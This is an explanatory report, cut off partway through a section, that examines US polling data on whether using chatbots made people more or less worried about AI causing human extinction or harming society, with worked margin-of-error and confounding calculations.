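# Did using chatbots make people more worried about AI catastrophe? The survey evidence

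## What the surveys asked and what would count as an answer

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. By April 2023, American pollsters were asking whether artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity, and nearly half of US adults said the possibility concerned them. The published figures point in opposite directions on whether using chatbots produced this worry, as the timing might suggest. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. But Gallup's *AI* reported in June 2025 that 71% of daily users of generative AI called it just another technological advance, compared with 35% of people who never used it.

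Findings like these have encouraged three views. The first is that using chatbots made people more worried, perhaps because someone who has seen a machine write a passable essay takes talk of superhuman AI more seriously. The second is that use made people more comfortable, as a strange technology became an ordinary tool. Gallup leans toward this view and suggests that as usage expands "acceptance may follow". The third is that worry rose for reasons that had little to do with people's own use, such as news coverage and public warnings, and that users differ from non-users mainly because the people who take up chatbots were already different from those who don't.

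Much of the disagreement comes from confusing four questions: whether chatbot users worried more than non-users, whether they still did when compared with non-users of the same age and background, whether using chatbots changed anyone's mind, and whether chatbot use explains the rise in worry across the country. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others, and each needs a different kind of data.

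### What the pollsters asked

YouGov asked people how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In this report, "extinction concern" means answering "very" or "somewhat" concerned. On 3 April 2023, 19% of 20,810 US adults were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. A few days later, YouGov put nearly the same question to 1,000 adult citizens and got 18% and 28%. The split between users and non-users comes from this smaller poll.

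Gallup asked people to choose between two statements. One described AI as the latest in a long line of advances that humans will learn to use, and the other as something very different that "threatens to harm humans and society". The public split 49% to 49%. The second statement is a mild form of catastrophe worry, which includes any answer that AI threatens humanity or civilisation. Extinction concern is the most extreme form. General concern is unease about AI in daily life or its effect on society, with no mention of catastrophe. Someone can be very worried about privacy or jobs, for example, without ever having thought about extinction.

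The surveys also defined "user" differently. Gallup counted daily users of generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that create text, images or music. YouGov asked about "AI tools" and let people decide what counted. In its *Daily Survey* (2023), from late January of that year, 23% of adult citizens said they used AI tools very or somewhat often. Only 12% of those who had heard of ChatGPT had used it, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, so most of the frequent users of "AI tools" had probably never used a chatbot.

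### How many people used chatbots

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation. Its *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 14% of US adults had tried ChatGPT by mid-March 2023, when 42% had heard nothing about it. The share was 18% by July, according to Pew's *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in February 2026. For chatbots of any brand, it reports 33% in 2024 and 49% in February 2026, when 24% of adults used one every day.

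In March 2023 Pew counted people who had used ChatGPT for fun, learning or work, and from July it asked whether they had ever used it. Until 2026 it asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT, so some of the latest jump in use may be an artefact, though the doubling between 2023 and 2025 is not. Only about one in seven American adults had ever tried ChatGPT when YouGov found its large gap in extinction concern.

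### The gap between users and non-users

A single poll and a crosstab, a table that splits the answers to one survey question by the answers to another, are enough to find out whether users worried more than non-users. The excerpt below, from a crosstab in YouGov's January 2023 poll, splits use of AI tools by age.

| How often people use AI tools | All | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
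| Very often | 6% | 9% | 7% | 4% | 5% |
| Somewhat often | 17% | 29% | 29% | 8% | 6% |
| Not very often | 29% | 22% | 25% | 36% | 27% |
| Never | 32% | 23% | 27% | 34% | 44% |
| Not sure | 16% | 16% | 11% | 18% | 19% |
| Number of people | 989 | 204 | 221 | 345 | 219 |

The percentages run down each column, so the table shows that 44% of people aged 65 and over never use AI tools, not that 44% of never-users are 65 or over. The user gap is the percentage of users who gave a worried answer minus the percentage of non-users who did. YouGov's gap in April 2023 was +26 percentage points. Gallup's was about −36, since nearly everyone who rejected the reassuring statement chose the threatening one.

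Part of any such gap may be due to chance, because pollsters interview only a sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different figures. The margin of error measures this variation. It is usually set so that about 95 samples in 100 would give a figure within the margin of what interviewing everybody would give. For a simple random sample of *n* people, a share *p* of whom give a particular answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

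The margin is larger for a subgroup because *n* is only the number of people in that subgroup. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional body, describes a survey of 1,000 adults with a margin of 3 points overall and 6.9 points for the 200 Hispanic people in it. Weighting, or counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, widens the margin further. YouGov's January poll had a margin of 3.7 points, while the formula without weighting gives 3.1.

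The user gap is the difference between two subgroups, so its margin of error is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. If the April poll included about as many frequent users and never-users as the January poll (roughly 230 and 320 people), the margin of error on its gap was about 10 points, and a gap of 26 points is well above that.

All of this arithmetic assumes that respondents were picked at random. Pew uses probability samples, drawing home addresses at random so that nearly every adult has some chance of being invited. YouGov uses opt-in samples, in which volunteers arrive through advertisements, reward sites or sign-up pages, and the pollster selects and weights them to resemble the population. AAPOR holds that the margin of error does not apply to opt-in polls, so the 3-point margin YouGov reported for its April poll holds only if its selection and weighting worked.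 AAPOR's *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012) acknowledges that probability samples have a weakness too, because many invited people never take part.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* measures how much the difference matters in practice. In 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each type, totaling 29,937 adults, and checked the answers against 28 official statistics. The probability samples were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, on a slightly shorter list of statistics, the averages were 3.6 and 11.2.

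Pew traces much of the opt-in error to bogus respondents, who hurry through surveys for the reward and tend to say yes to everything. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that 7% of an opt-in sample from November 2024 said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station. The best-known poll distorted in this way, from December 2023, found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that the figure was 3% when the question was repeated on a probability sample. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* notes that the original poll drew its respondents from YouGov's volunteers.

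Respondents who agree with whatever is put in front of them can create a false gap in worry between frequent users and everyone else. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 respondents do this, and so claim both to use AI often and to fear extinction. Among the other 930, suppose that use and worry are unrelated, with 17% using AI often and 42% concerned. The totals would be very close to YouGov's, at 23% frequent users and 46% concerned. But 60% of frequent users would be concerned, compared with 42% of everyone else, and the 70 respondents would account for the whole 18-point gap. One result in the April 2023 poll counts against this as the main explanation. The same respondents should have produced a gap of about 11 points on fear of nuclear weapons, but YouGov found 70% of frequent users and 69% of never-users concerned.

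### The gap that remains after adjustment

Even a perfectly measured user gap can mislead if there is a confounder, meaning a trait that affects both who uses chatbots and who worries. A confounder can create a user gap or hide one, and age is the obvious candidate. In the table above, 38% of adults under 30 used AI tools at least somewhat often, compared with 11% of those 65 and over. In YouGov's April poll, 60% of the younger group had extinction concern, compared with 30% of the older group.

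Put 100 people from each age group in a room and assume that using AI has no effect on anyone's opinion. The room holds 49 frequent users, most of them young, and 53% of them are concerned. It holds 67 never-users, most of them old, and 40% of them are concerned. Age alone has produced a gap of 13 points, half of what YouGov reported. (The real contribution would be smaller, since the example leaves out everyone between 30 and 64.)

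The users' youth can have the opposite effect on a different question. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that in August 2023 older Americans had more general concern about AI than younger ones, 61% against 42%. On that question, being younger would make users look calmer. Gallup reports that answers to its two-statement question hardly varied with age or sex, so neither can account for much of its 36-point difference.

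The adjusted gap is the user gap that remains when one compares users and non-users of the same age, education, sex and party. Ordinary crosstabs do not show it because they split the answers by one trait at a time. To calculate it, an analyst needs each respondent's full set of answers and a sample large enough to include more than a handful of people in groups such as older women who use chatbots daily. Even then, the analyst can adjust only for traits that the pollster measured. Pollsters seldom ask about interest in technology or an optimistic temperament, either of which may matter as much as age.

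### Whether use changed anyone's mind

Even if the gap survives every adjustment, people's opinions of AI could still explain who uses it. Gallup found that 64% of Americans planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible. To the extent that they meant it, people who already disliked AI stayed non-users, and users would look more comfortable with AI even if chatbots had reassured no one.

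Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment, in which they randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others not to, then ask everyone the same questions. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' answers. If 50% of the chatbot group and 46% of the other group were concerned about extinction, the effect would be +4 points. Apart from chance differences, random assignment balances the groups on every trait, including traits nobody thought to measure. But experiments usually last minutes or weeks, so their results may not apply to years of daily use.

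A panel, a survey that interviews the same people more than once, covers longer periods. It lets researchers see whether people who took up chatbots between two interviews shifted more than people who did not. Each person serves as their own point of comparison, which removes the influence of fixed traits, but not of events: a new job in a technology firm might bring both a chatbot and a new opinion about AI. (Pollsters also use "panel" for a standing pool of respondents. A poll drawn from such a pool is still a snapshot unless someone links one person's answers over time.)

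### Whether use explains the national rise

Measuring how much chatbot use raised public worry requires answers to the same survey question at several dates, the share of the public who started using chatbots between those dates, and an estimate of how much using them changes a person's worry. The rise caused directly by use is roughly the share of adults who became users multiplied by the average effect on each of them.

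In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose 14 points, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. About 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by then. For their own use to account for the whole rise, it would have had to increase the share concerned among users by 78 points (14 divided by 0.18). But if users started out like everyone else, 38% of them were already concerned, and converting the other 62% would have raised the national figure by only 11 points. Personal use of ChatGPT cannot plausibly have produced most of the rise, though the calculation doesn't cover the effect of reading about ChatGPT or hearing a friend describe it.

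Extinction concern is harder to treat this way because YouGov first polled on it in April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI …* (2023), a November poll of 1,989 adults, 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned. The combined 43% is 3 points below April's total, a change about as large as chance alone could produce.

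As more people use chatbots, any effect of use on worry moves national opinion more. A treatment effect of 10 points in either direction would have moved it by less than 2 points in mid-2023, and would move it by about 5 with half the country using chatbots. In polling by Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, while the number of users grew throughout. A constant effect of personal use, in either direction, would not by itself produce that fall and rise.

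## The view that chatbot users worried more about human extinction

The main evidence for this view is a YouGov poll of 1,000 US adult citizens, conducted from 7 to 11 April 2023. In that poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI causing human extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. YouGov had reordered its questions so that earlier ones would not prime people to fear AI, which makes it less likely that biased questions produced the result.

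Occasional users seem to have fallen in between. YouGov's article has no figure for them, but the other numbers imply one. Suppose that 23% of respondents used AI tools often and 32% never did, as in the January *Daily Survey*. For 46% of the whole sample to be concerned, the share among everyone else (people who used the tools "not very often" or weren't sure) must have been about 44%:

(0.46 − 0.23 × 0.63 − 0.32 × 0.37) / 0.45 ≈ 0.44

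Assuming other plausible shares of users gives a figure between 41% and 47%. Concern therefore seems to have risen with use, from 37% to somewhere in the forties to 63%. Epidemiologists call this a dose-response pattern and count it as evidence of a causal link. It is weaker evidence here, because the more interested people are in technology, the more they could both use chatbots and worry about AI.

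### Could chance have produced the gap?

YouGov's article does not give the size of either group, but polls from before and after it provide a rough range. In June, YouGov (2023) offered more precise answers than in January, and 20% of respondents said they used AI tools at least weekly, another 8% several times a month, and 42% never. Together, the two polls suggest that a sample of 1,000 would include 200 to 280 frequent users and 320 to 420 people who never used them.

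With the January sizes of 230 and 320, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The sampling variance of a percentage is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For frequent users it is 0.63 × 0.37 / 230 = 0.00101, and for never-users 0.37 × 0.63 / 320 = 0.00073.
2. The variance of the gap is the sum, 0.00174. Its square root, 0.042, is the standard error: the typical distance between the gap in a sample and the gap in the population, here 4.2 percentage points.
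3. Weighting adds to the error. The weights in the January poll had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.64, which multiplies the variance by about 1 + 0.64² = 1.41 and the standard error by 1.19. That makes 5.0 points.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 9.7 points, so the gap in the population was probably between 16 and 36 points.

The margin of error is 10.1 points with the smallest plausible groups and 8.7 with the largest. It would reach 26 points only if each group had about 37 people. If users and never-users had really been equally worried, a gap of 26 points in either direction would appear in roughly one poll in a million. Even if YouGov had compared the two groups on a hundred questions and published only the most striking result, chance would be a very poor explanation.

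This rules out chance, but not the problems of opt-in samples, such as respondents who say yes to everything. It also doesn't rule out a difference in temperament between users and never-users. Never-users were also less concerned about some threats unrelated to AI, though they were not less concerned about nuclear weapons.

Frequent users may also have been more likely to have an opinion. When YouGov asked the same respondents about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, frequent users were at least as likely as Americans overall to support it, more likely to oppose it, and much less likely to be unsure. If answers to the extinction question followed a similar pattern, part of the gap reflects never-users who had no view rather than never-users who were unconcerned. For example, if 25% of never-users and 5% of frequent users had been unsure about extinction, then among people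 with an opinion, 49% of never-users and 66% of frequent users would be concerned. The gap would fall to 17 points, which would still be hard to explain by chance.

### Do people who know more about AI worry more?

YouGov polled 1,110 adult citizens in late November and early December 2024 and found that 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults. Excluding that group from the 36% lowers it to about 34%, which makes the gap 15 points. But only 12% of the sample, about 133 people, said they knew a great deal, so the gap has a margin of error of 11 or 12 points. If the two groups did not really differ, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The difference is probably real, but much less certain than the gap from April 2023.

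The result also measures how much people said they knew, not how much they used chatbots. Someone can follow AI researchers' warnings without ever opening a chatbot, or ask ChatGPT for recipes every night without learning anything about AI. Claiming to know "a great deal" also takes some confidence, which may go along with strong opinions in general.

Figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, show that familiarity with AI is only loosely related to use. On a question about familiarity with AI in February and March 2026, 45% of heavy users answered "a great deal", compared with 17% of light users and 11% of non-users. Because light users outnumbered heavy users, roughly a third of the people who gave that answer were light users or non-users.

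These shares give a rough estimate of how much knowledge could contribute to a user gap. Heavy users were 34 points more likely than non-users to answer "a great deal". If people who gave that answer were 15 points more likely to be concerned about extinction, as in YouGov's 2024 poll, the difference in knowledge would make heavy users only about 5 points more likely than non-users to be concerned (34% of 15). The two polls defined their groups differently, so the figure is approximate, but it is far below 26 points.

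Having worked in the technology industry is a measure of familiarity with technology that is harder to exaggerate than self-reported knowledge. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and personal privacy* reports a poll of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Among people who had ever worked in the industry, 43% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. The 2-point difference gives no reason to think that familiarity makes people more fearful, though the question was about any technology, not AI in particular.

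*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) invited every Harvard undergraduate to take part in April 2024. It received 326 responses and kept 273, excluding students who failed an attention check. The 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI or machine learning agreed more often than the other 175 with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If classes and opinions were unrelated, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 5 times in 1,000. Students who had taken a class were also more likely to expect AI to surpass humans at nearly everything within 30 years, and the equivalent probability for that difference was about 24 in 1,000.

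The survey supports a link between studying AI and taking extinction seriously. It provides almost no evidence of a link with using AI, because 87.5% of the students used generative AI and only 34 did not. Even if all 34 were among the students who hadn't taken an AI class, 81% of that group would still be users. The comparison is therefore mostly between users who had studied AI and users who hadn't. The difference might come from what the classes taught or from the kind of student who signs up for them. Men were more likely than women to expect AI to surpass humans soon, so if the AI classes had a higher share of men, that could explain some of the difference.

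The survey also offers slight evidence against the view that using chatbots raises worry. Almost all the students used chatbots, and around 40% agreed with the extinction statement. When YouGov put the same statement to US adults in June 2023, 55% agreed, although a much smaller share of them used AI. The comparison is rough, because the students were younger and better educated than the public and could choose "neutral" where YouGov offered "not sure".

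### Did the gap last?

YouGov kept asking about both extinction and AI use, but it did not repeat the 2023 comparison in its reports on the later polls. The table lists the closest result from each report.

| Poll | People | Extinction concern | Extinction concern by use or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | Never use AI tools: 37%; use them somewhat or very often: 63% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | Know "a great deal" about AI: 49% |
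| March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | Not reported |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | Not reported |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | Not reported |

YouGov could have compared extinction concern by how often people used AI. It reported weekly users' views of AI's effect on society in March 2025 (YouGov) and June 2025 (YouGov (2025)), but gave extinction concern only for the public as a whole. The detailed tables from YouGov (2026) break down the extinction question by sex, age, race, education, party, vote, income and region, but not by how often respondents used AI tools, which they had just reported. The published results therefore don't show whether the 26-point gap lasted, shrank or reversed.

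Changes in concern by age are one indirect sign that the gap in concern between weekly AI users and everyone else shrank. In April 2023, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about extinction. In 2026, 43% of the younger group and 44% of the older group were concerned. Young adults were still the heaviest users in March 2025, when 50% of those under 30 used AI at least weekly, compared with 23% of adults 30 and over. If weekly use still went with 26 points more concern, that difference in use would by itself make adults under 30 about 7 points more concerned than everyone older. In 2026 they were about 2 points less concerned. This is only a hint, because the margin of error on this comparison is around 9 points and older people may have become worried for other reasons.

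The age comparisons in *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried about it* (Olson, 2026) also don't show that chatbot users worried more about extinction, though they can look like support for that view. They don't separate users from non-users, and they concern harm to society rather than extinction. Among US adults under 30, 66% have used a chatbot and 48% think AI will do society more harm than good over the next two decades. Among those 65 and over, the shares are 23% and 35%. These figures are compatible with users being either more or less worried than non-users. For example, the 48% could arise if 40% of young users and 64% of young non-users expected more harm than good.

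### How using a chatbot could raise worry

The proposed mechanism is that seeing a machine hold a conversation makes a more capable machine easier to imagine. Someone who knew AI only from films might ask ChatGPT to write a difficult letter, get a good one within seconds, and find the idea of a machine that outthinks people less far-fetched than before. This would be an instance of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it is easy to picture.

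To go from that impression to worrying about extinction, a person also has to conclude that machines will probably become smarter than people, that such machines could kill everyone, and that the possibility is worth worrying about. Using chatbots could have a large effect on the earlier conclusions and very little on the last.

Some evidence supports the early ones. About 85% of the Harvard students said that recent progress in AI had surprised them. In YouGov's March 2025 poll, 56% of weekly users thought AI likely to become smarter than people, compared with 43% of everyone else. Another 14% and 13% thought it already was. Together that makes 70% of weekly users and 56% of others, a gap well outside the margin of error of about 8 points. (People who expect a lot from AI may also be the ones who take it up, so this doesn't show that use changed their minds.)

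But if users worried more only because more of them expected smarter-than-human machines, the 14-point difference in belief could explain at most 14 points of the 26-point gap in worry, even if every one of those extra believers became concerned. Belief could explain the whole gap from April 2023 only if the difference in belief was nearly twice as large then, or if users held the belief more firmly.

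The results for technology workers suggest that the argument fails in its later steps. In the early 2026 poll, 54% of people with experience in the technology industry thought a technology was likely to become more intelligent than people, compared with 46% of all adults, but they were barely more worried about extinction than adults overall.

The April 2023 gap also appeared very early for an effect that depends on talking to chatbots. Pew found that 14% of adults had tried ChatGPT by mid-March. Even if all of them were among YouGov's frequent users of AI tools, they would have made up only about 60% of that group. If the other 40%, who used other tools, were no more worried than never-users, then 80% of the ChatGPT users would have had to be concerned about extinction for the whole group to reach 63%. Talking to a chatbot might explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all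 of it.

Seeing ChatGPT's output could plausibly make capable machines easier to imagine, even for people who hadn't used it themselves. In the January 2023 poll, 38% of those who had heard of ChatGPT had seen text it generated for someone else, while 12% had used it. This explanation changes the claim from one about use to one about exposure. The gap in worry between users and non-users could then understate the effect, since many non-users had also seen ChatGPT's output.

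### What the mechanism predicts

If this mechanism is right, first-time users' worry should jump soon after they start using chatbots, most of all among those who had expected little of them. First-time users should also come to expect more of future AI, and people who had already watched someone else use a chatbot should change less. A panel survey or an experiment could test for the jump, which would not appear if worried people were simply more inclined to try chatbots.

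The prediction for heavy users depends on how the impression builds up. If one good conversation is enough, heavy and light users should be about equally worried, and both more worried than non-users. If every new feat adds something, heavy users should worry most, which fits the pattern of April 2023. But heavy users also see more mistakes, such as invented sources and miscounted lists, which could make it harder to picture the program as a threat to humanity. If so, worry should be highest among light users. A theory that allows for both feats and failures can fit almost any result, so it predicts little about heavy users unless its supporters say in advance which will have the larger effect.

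Comparing users of better and worse models is a cleaner test. If the view is right, then among people who use chatbots equally often, those with the more capable model should worry more, and people who move to a better one should become more worried. The April 2024 Harvard survey could have tested part of this. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, required a paid subscription, and 71 of the AI users surveyed paid for AI products while 168 did not. Hirabayashi and colleagues compared the two groups' study habits but did not report a comparison of their views on extinction. Such a comparison would have needed to account for financial differences, because students who received no financial aid were about twice as likely to pay as those who did.

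The mechanism also implies that worry should have grown as models improved. Models in 2026 were far more capable than those of early 2023, and the share of adult citizens using AI tools at least weekly rose from 20% in June 2023 to 37% in spring 2026. Yet concern about extinction went from 46% to 45% over the same period. This is evidence against a strong effect, though a rise in worry among users could have been offset if people who didn't use AI became less worried.

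## The view that using chatbots made people more comfortable with AI

Since 2025, pollsters who compared people by how much they used AI have found the opposite of YouGov's April 2023 result. Regular users were less worried than everyone else, usually by 20 points or more. None of the published comparisons was about extinction. But five organisations found this pattern using differently worded questions, and several of them used probability samples.

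### How much calmer regular users were

The widest gap is the 36 points in Gallup's June 2025 poll, where 71% of daily users of generative AI and 35% of never-users called AI just another advance. The poll's overall results suggest that less frequent users fell in between. Of all adults, 49% gave that answer and 41% never used generative AI. If daily users made up 10% to 20% of adults, then 52% to 56% of less frequent users must have given that answer, so comfort seems to have risen steadily with use.

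Later that month, YouGov asked 1,112 adult citizens about AI's effect on society. Among people who used AI tools at least weekly, 51% expected a positive effect and 27% a negative one. Among all adults, only 26% expected a positive effect and 47% a negative one. Weekly users were 32% of the public, so the share of everyone else who expected a negative effect was about 56%:

(0.47 − 0.32 × 0.27) / 0.68 ≈ 0.56

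By the same method, only about 14% of everyone else expected a positive effect. YouGov surveyed its opt-in volunteers both for this poll and for its April 2023 poll, which found users more worried about extinction. The type of sample therefore can't fully explain why the polls disagree.

Surveys that defined use more broadly found the same pattern. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reported a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Among those who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, 42% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 62% of those who interacted with it less than several times a week. "Interacting" with AI could include reading an automatic film recommendation, so these groups are not the same as chatbot users and non-users.

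For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, asked people how often they used AI "for personal activities". In November 2025, 31% of daily users and 65% of people who never used it expected AI to make American society worse over the next 20 years.

The most recent figures come from two waves of a survey of about 1,300 adults, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it up to a few times, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day. In February and March, 46% of non-users, 47% of light users and 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the US over the next ten years. In June and July, the shares were 54%, 40% and 29%.

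| Poll | Worried answer | Most frequent users | Non-users or least frequent users | User gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 42% | 62% | −20 |
| Gallup, June 2025 | AI threatens to harm humans and society | about 29% | about 65% | about −36 |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Negative effect on society | 27% | about 56% | about −29 |
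| NORC, November 2025 | AI will make society worse | 31% | 65% | −34 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Negative impact on the US | 34% | 46% | −12 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Negative impact on the US | 29% | 54% | −25 |

Only Annenberg's gap from February and March is close to its margin of error, which is about 10 points. The gap then doubled in four months, but that change has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could be due to chance.

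The wider gap could also reflect people moving between the groups. Non-users grew from 16% to 21% of adults between the two waves. Multiplying those shares by the percentages above shows that non-users who expected a negative impact went from about 7% of adults to 11%, while all other non-users went from about 9% to 10%. Most of the growth in non-use was among people with a negative view. If people who disliked AI stopped using it, the gap would have widened even if using AI had reassured no one. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both waves and could check whether the negative view or the non-use came first, but its report gives the change in opinion only for the sample as a whole.

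### Did comfort rise with occasional use?

In NORC's November poll, 63% of occasional chatbot users expected AI to make society worse, almost the same as the 65% of people who never used one. The share was 47% among weekly users and lower still among daily users. The similarity between occasional users and never-users suggests that trying a chatbot isn't enough to reassure people. Annenberg's results were mixed, as light users were no calmer than non-users in the spring but 14 points calmer in the summer.

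Kennedy and colleagues found little difference among frequent users. Of people who interacted with AI between several times a week and once a day, 45% were more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of those who interacted with it several times a day. In that survey, as in NORC's, the clearest difference was between people who used AI regularly and people who used it rarely or never.

Comfort might take weeks of regular use to build. But people also choose how often to use a chatbot. Someone who tries one twice and dislikes it becomes an occasional user, while someone who likes it may start using it every day. This would produce the same pattern even if nobody's opinion of AI changed.

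Hearing about AI seems to matter less than using it. In February 2026 results from Gottfried and colleagues, 39% of people who had heard or read a lot about AI expected it to have a negative impact on society, compared with 41% of those who had heard or read a little. Those who had heard a lot were more likely to expect a positive impact (20% against 13%) and less likely to be unsure. The survey included 2,605 chatbot users and 2,502 non-users, enough to measure a difference in attitudes between them to within about 3 points, but its tables of attitudes do not compare the two groups.

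### The harms that users expected as often as non-users

Heavy users were more relaxed about AI's impact in some areas of life, but not all. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 13 areas, and the gap between heavy users and other people varied widely among them. The table gives the share expecting a negative impact in eight of these areas.

| Area | Wave (2026) | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users | User gap |
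|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | June–July | 49% | 42% | 31% | −18 |
| Medical research | February–March | 27% | 17% | 10% | −17 |
| Government services | February–March | 40% | 33% | 24% | −16 |
| Children's safety online | June–July | 66% | 63% | 55% | −11 |
| Accuracy of online news | June–July | 57% | 50% | 49% | −8 |
| Jobs | June–July | 58% | 59% | 57% | −1 |
| Privacy and data security | June–July | 68% | 69% | 69% | +1 |
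| US competition with China | February–March | 37% | 43% | 45% | +8 |

The margins of error are about 10 points, so the last four rows show no clear difference between the groups. Heavy users and non-users were also about equally worried about their own jobs. Among people who were working, about 42% of heavy users and 46% of non-users were worried about losing work or hours because of AI.

These results suggest that users don't simply approve of AI in general, since a general liking should have shown up in their views on privacy and jobs too. The largest gaps are in areas where more helpful AI means better outcomes. A student who learns algebra from a chatbot has some reason to expect AI to be good for education. But someone who gets an excellent business letter from one has no reason to worry less about people who write such letters for a living, and may worry more.

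Worry about extinction is probably closer to worry about jobs than to worry about education. People who fear extinction usually have a much more capable future system in mind, and a pleasant experience with today's chatbots is little evidence of whether such a system would be safe. If so, users could be much more hopeful than non-users about AI in general but no less worried about catastrophe.

### What Gallup's prediction assumes

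Gallup suggested that acceptance of AI might spread as more people use it. That would happen only if using AI makes people more accepting of it, new users react as existing users did, and nothing else pushes opinion as hard in the other direction.

Gallup's figures would also fit if people's opinions of AI determined whether they used it, rather than the reverse. About 54% of those who saw AI as a threat would have to avoid generative AI, compared with 29% of those who saw it as just another advance. A gap of that size would not be surprising, since people have reason to avoid a technology they expect to harm them.

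Gallup's results for older technologies also suggest that part of the gap reflects who adopts new products. Users of voice assistants such as Alexa were 27 points more likely than non-users to take the favourable view of AI. The difference was about 20 points for smart devices, such as robot vacuums and fitness trackers, and for personalised content, such as film recommendations. Owning a robot vacuum is unlikely to change what someone thinks AI will do to humanity, so a more natural explanation is that people who buy such devices already like technology.

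Some of the 20 points must come from overlap, because people who own smart devices are probably also more likely to use generative AI. But overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if use caused all of the 36-point gap for generative AI, device owners would have to be about 56 points more likely than non-owners to be daily users instead of never-users (20 divided by 36), and fewer than a third of adults used generative AI even weekly. If general enthusiasm for technology accounts for most of the 20 points, it could account for roughly half of the 36.

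The remaining non-users may also be harder to reassure. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users for their reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54% and distrust of the answers for 45%. Only 29% said that not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year. People can invent reasons for a habit afterwards, but these answers fit the idea that many non-users avoid chatbots because of views they already hold.

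Suppose nonetheless that using chatbots does reassure people, and that this explains the whole 20-point gap in Pew's 2025 survey. The share of adults using chatbots rose by 16 points between the summer of 2024 and February 2026, so the share more concerned than excited should have fallen by about 3 points (16% of 20). The actual share was 51% in 2024 and, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% in June 2026. Other influences could easily have offset a 3-point fall, so the trend doesn't refute Gallup.

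The prediction fits young adults less well. In NORC's polls, the share of adults under 30 who used AI in their personal lives rose from 54% in April 2025 to 73% in November. Yet Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 11-point rise in the last year was the largest in any age group. Young users may still have been less worried than young non-users throughout, but if using AI did reassure young people, something else raised their concern by more.

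### Why comparing countries does not help

AI use and worry both vary widely between countries, so international polls may offer another test. The polling company Ipsos' regular AI Monitor survey covered 32 countries in 2026. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous. These results compare regions rather than users and non-users.

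Even if the calmer countries turned out to be the ones where more people use chatbots, it would not follow that users are calmer. Imagine two countries in which users are 10 points more nervous than non-users:

| | Share using chatbots | Users who are nervous | Non-users who are nervous | Everyone who is nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 43% | 33% | 40% |
| Country B | 30% | 67% | 57% | 60% |

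Suppose country A has more users and less nervousness than country B, although users are the more nervous group in both countries. Something else, such as a growing economy or friendlier news coverage, makes everyone in country A calmer. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. To learn about users from the AI Monitor, an analyst would have to compare them with non-users within each country.

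### How using a chatbot could lower worry

Using a chatbot might reassure people because they find it useful, feel in control of it, or see what it can't do.

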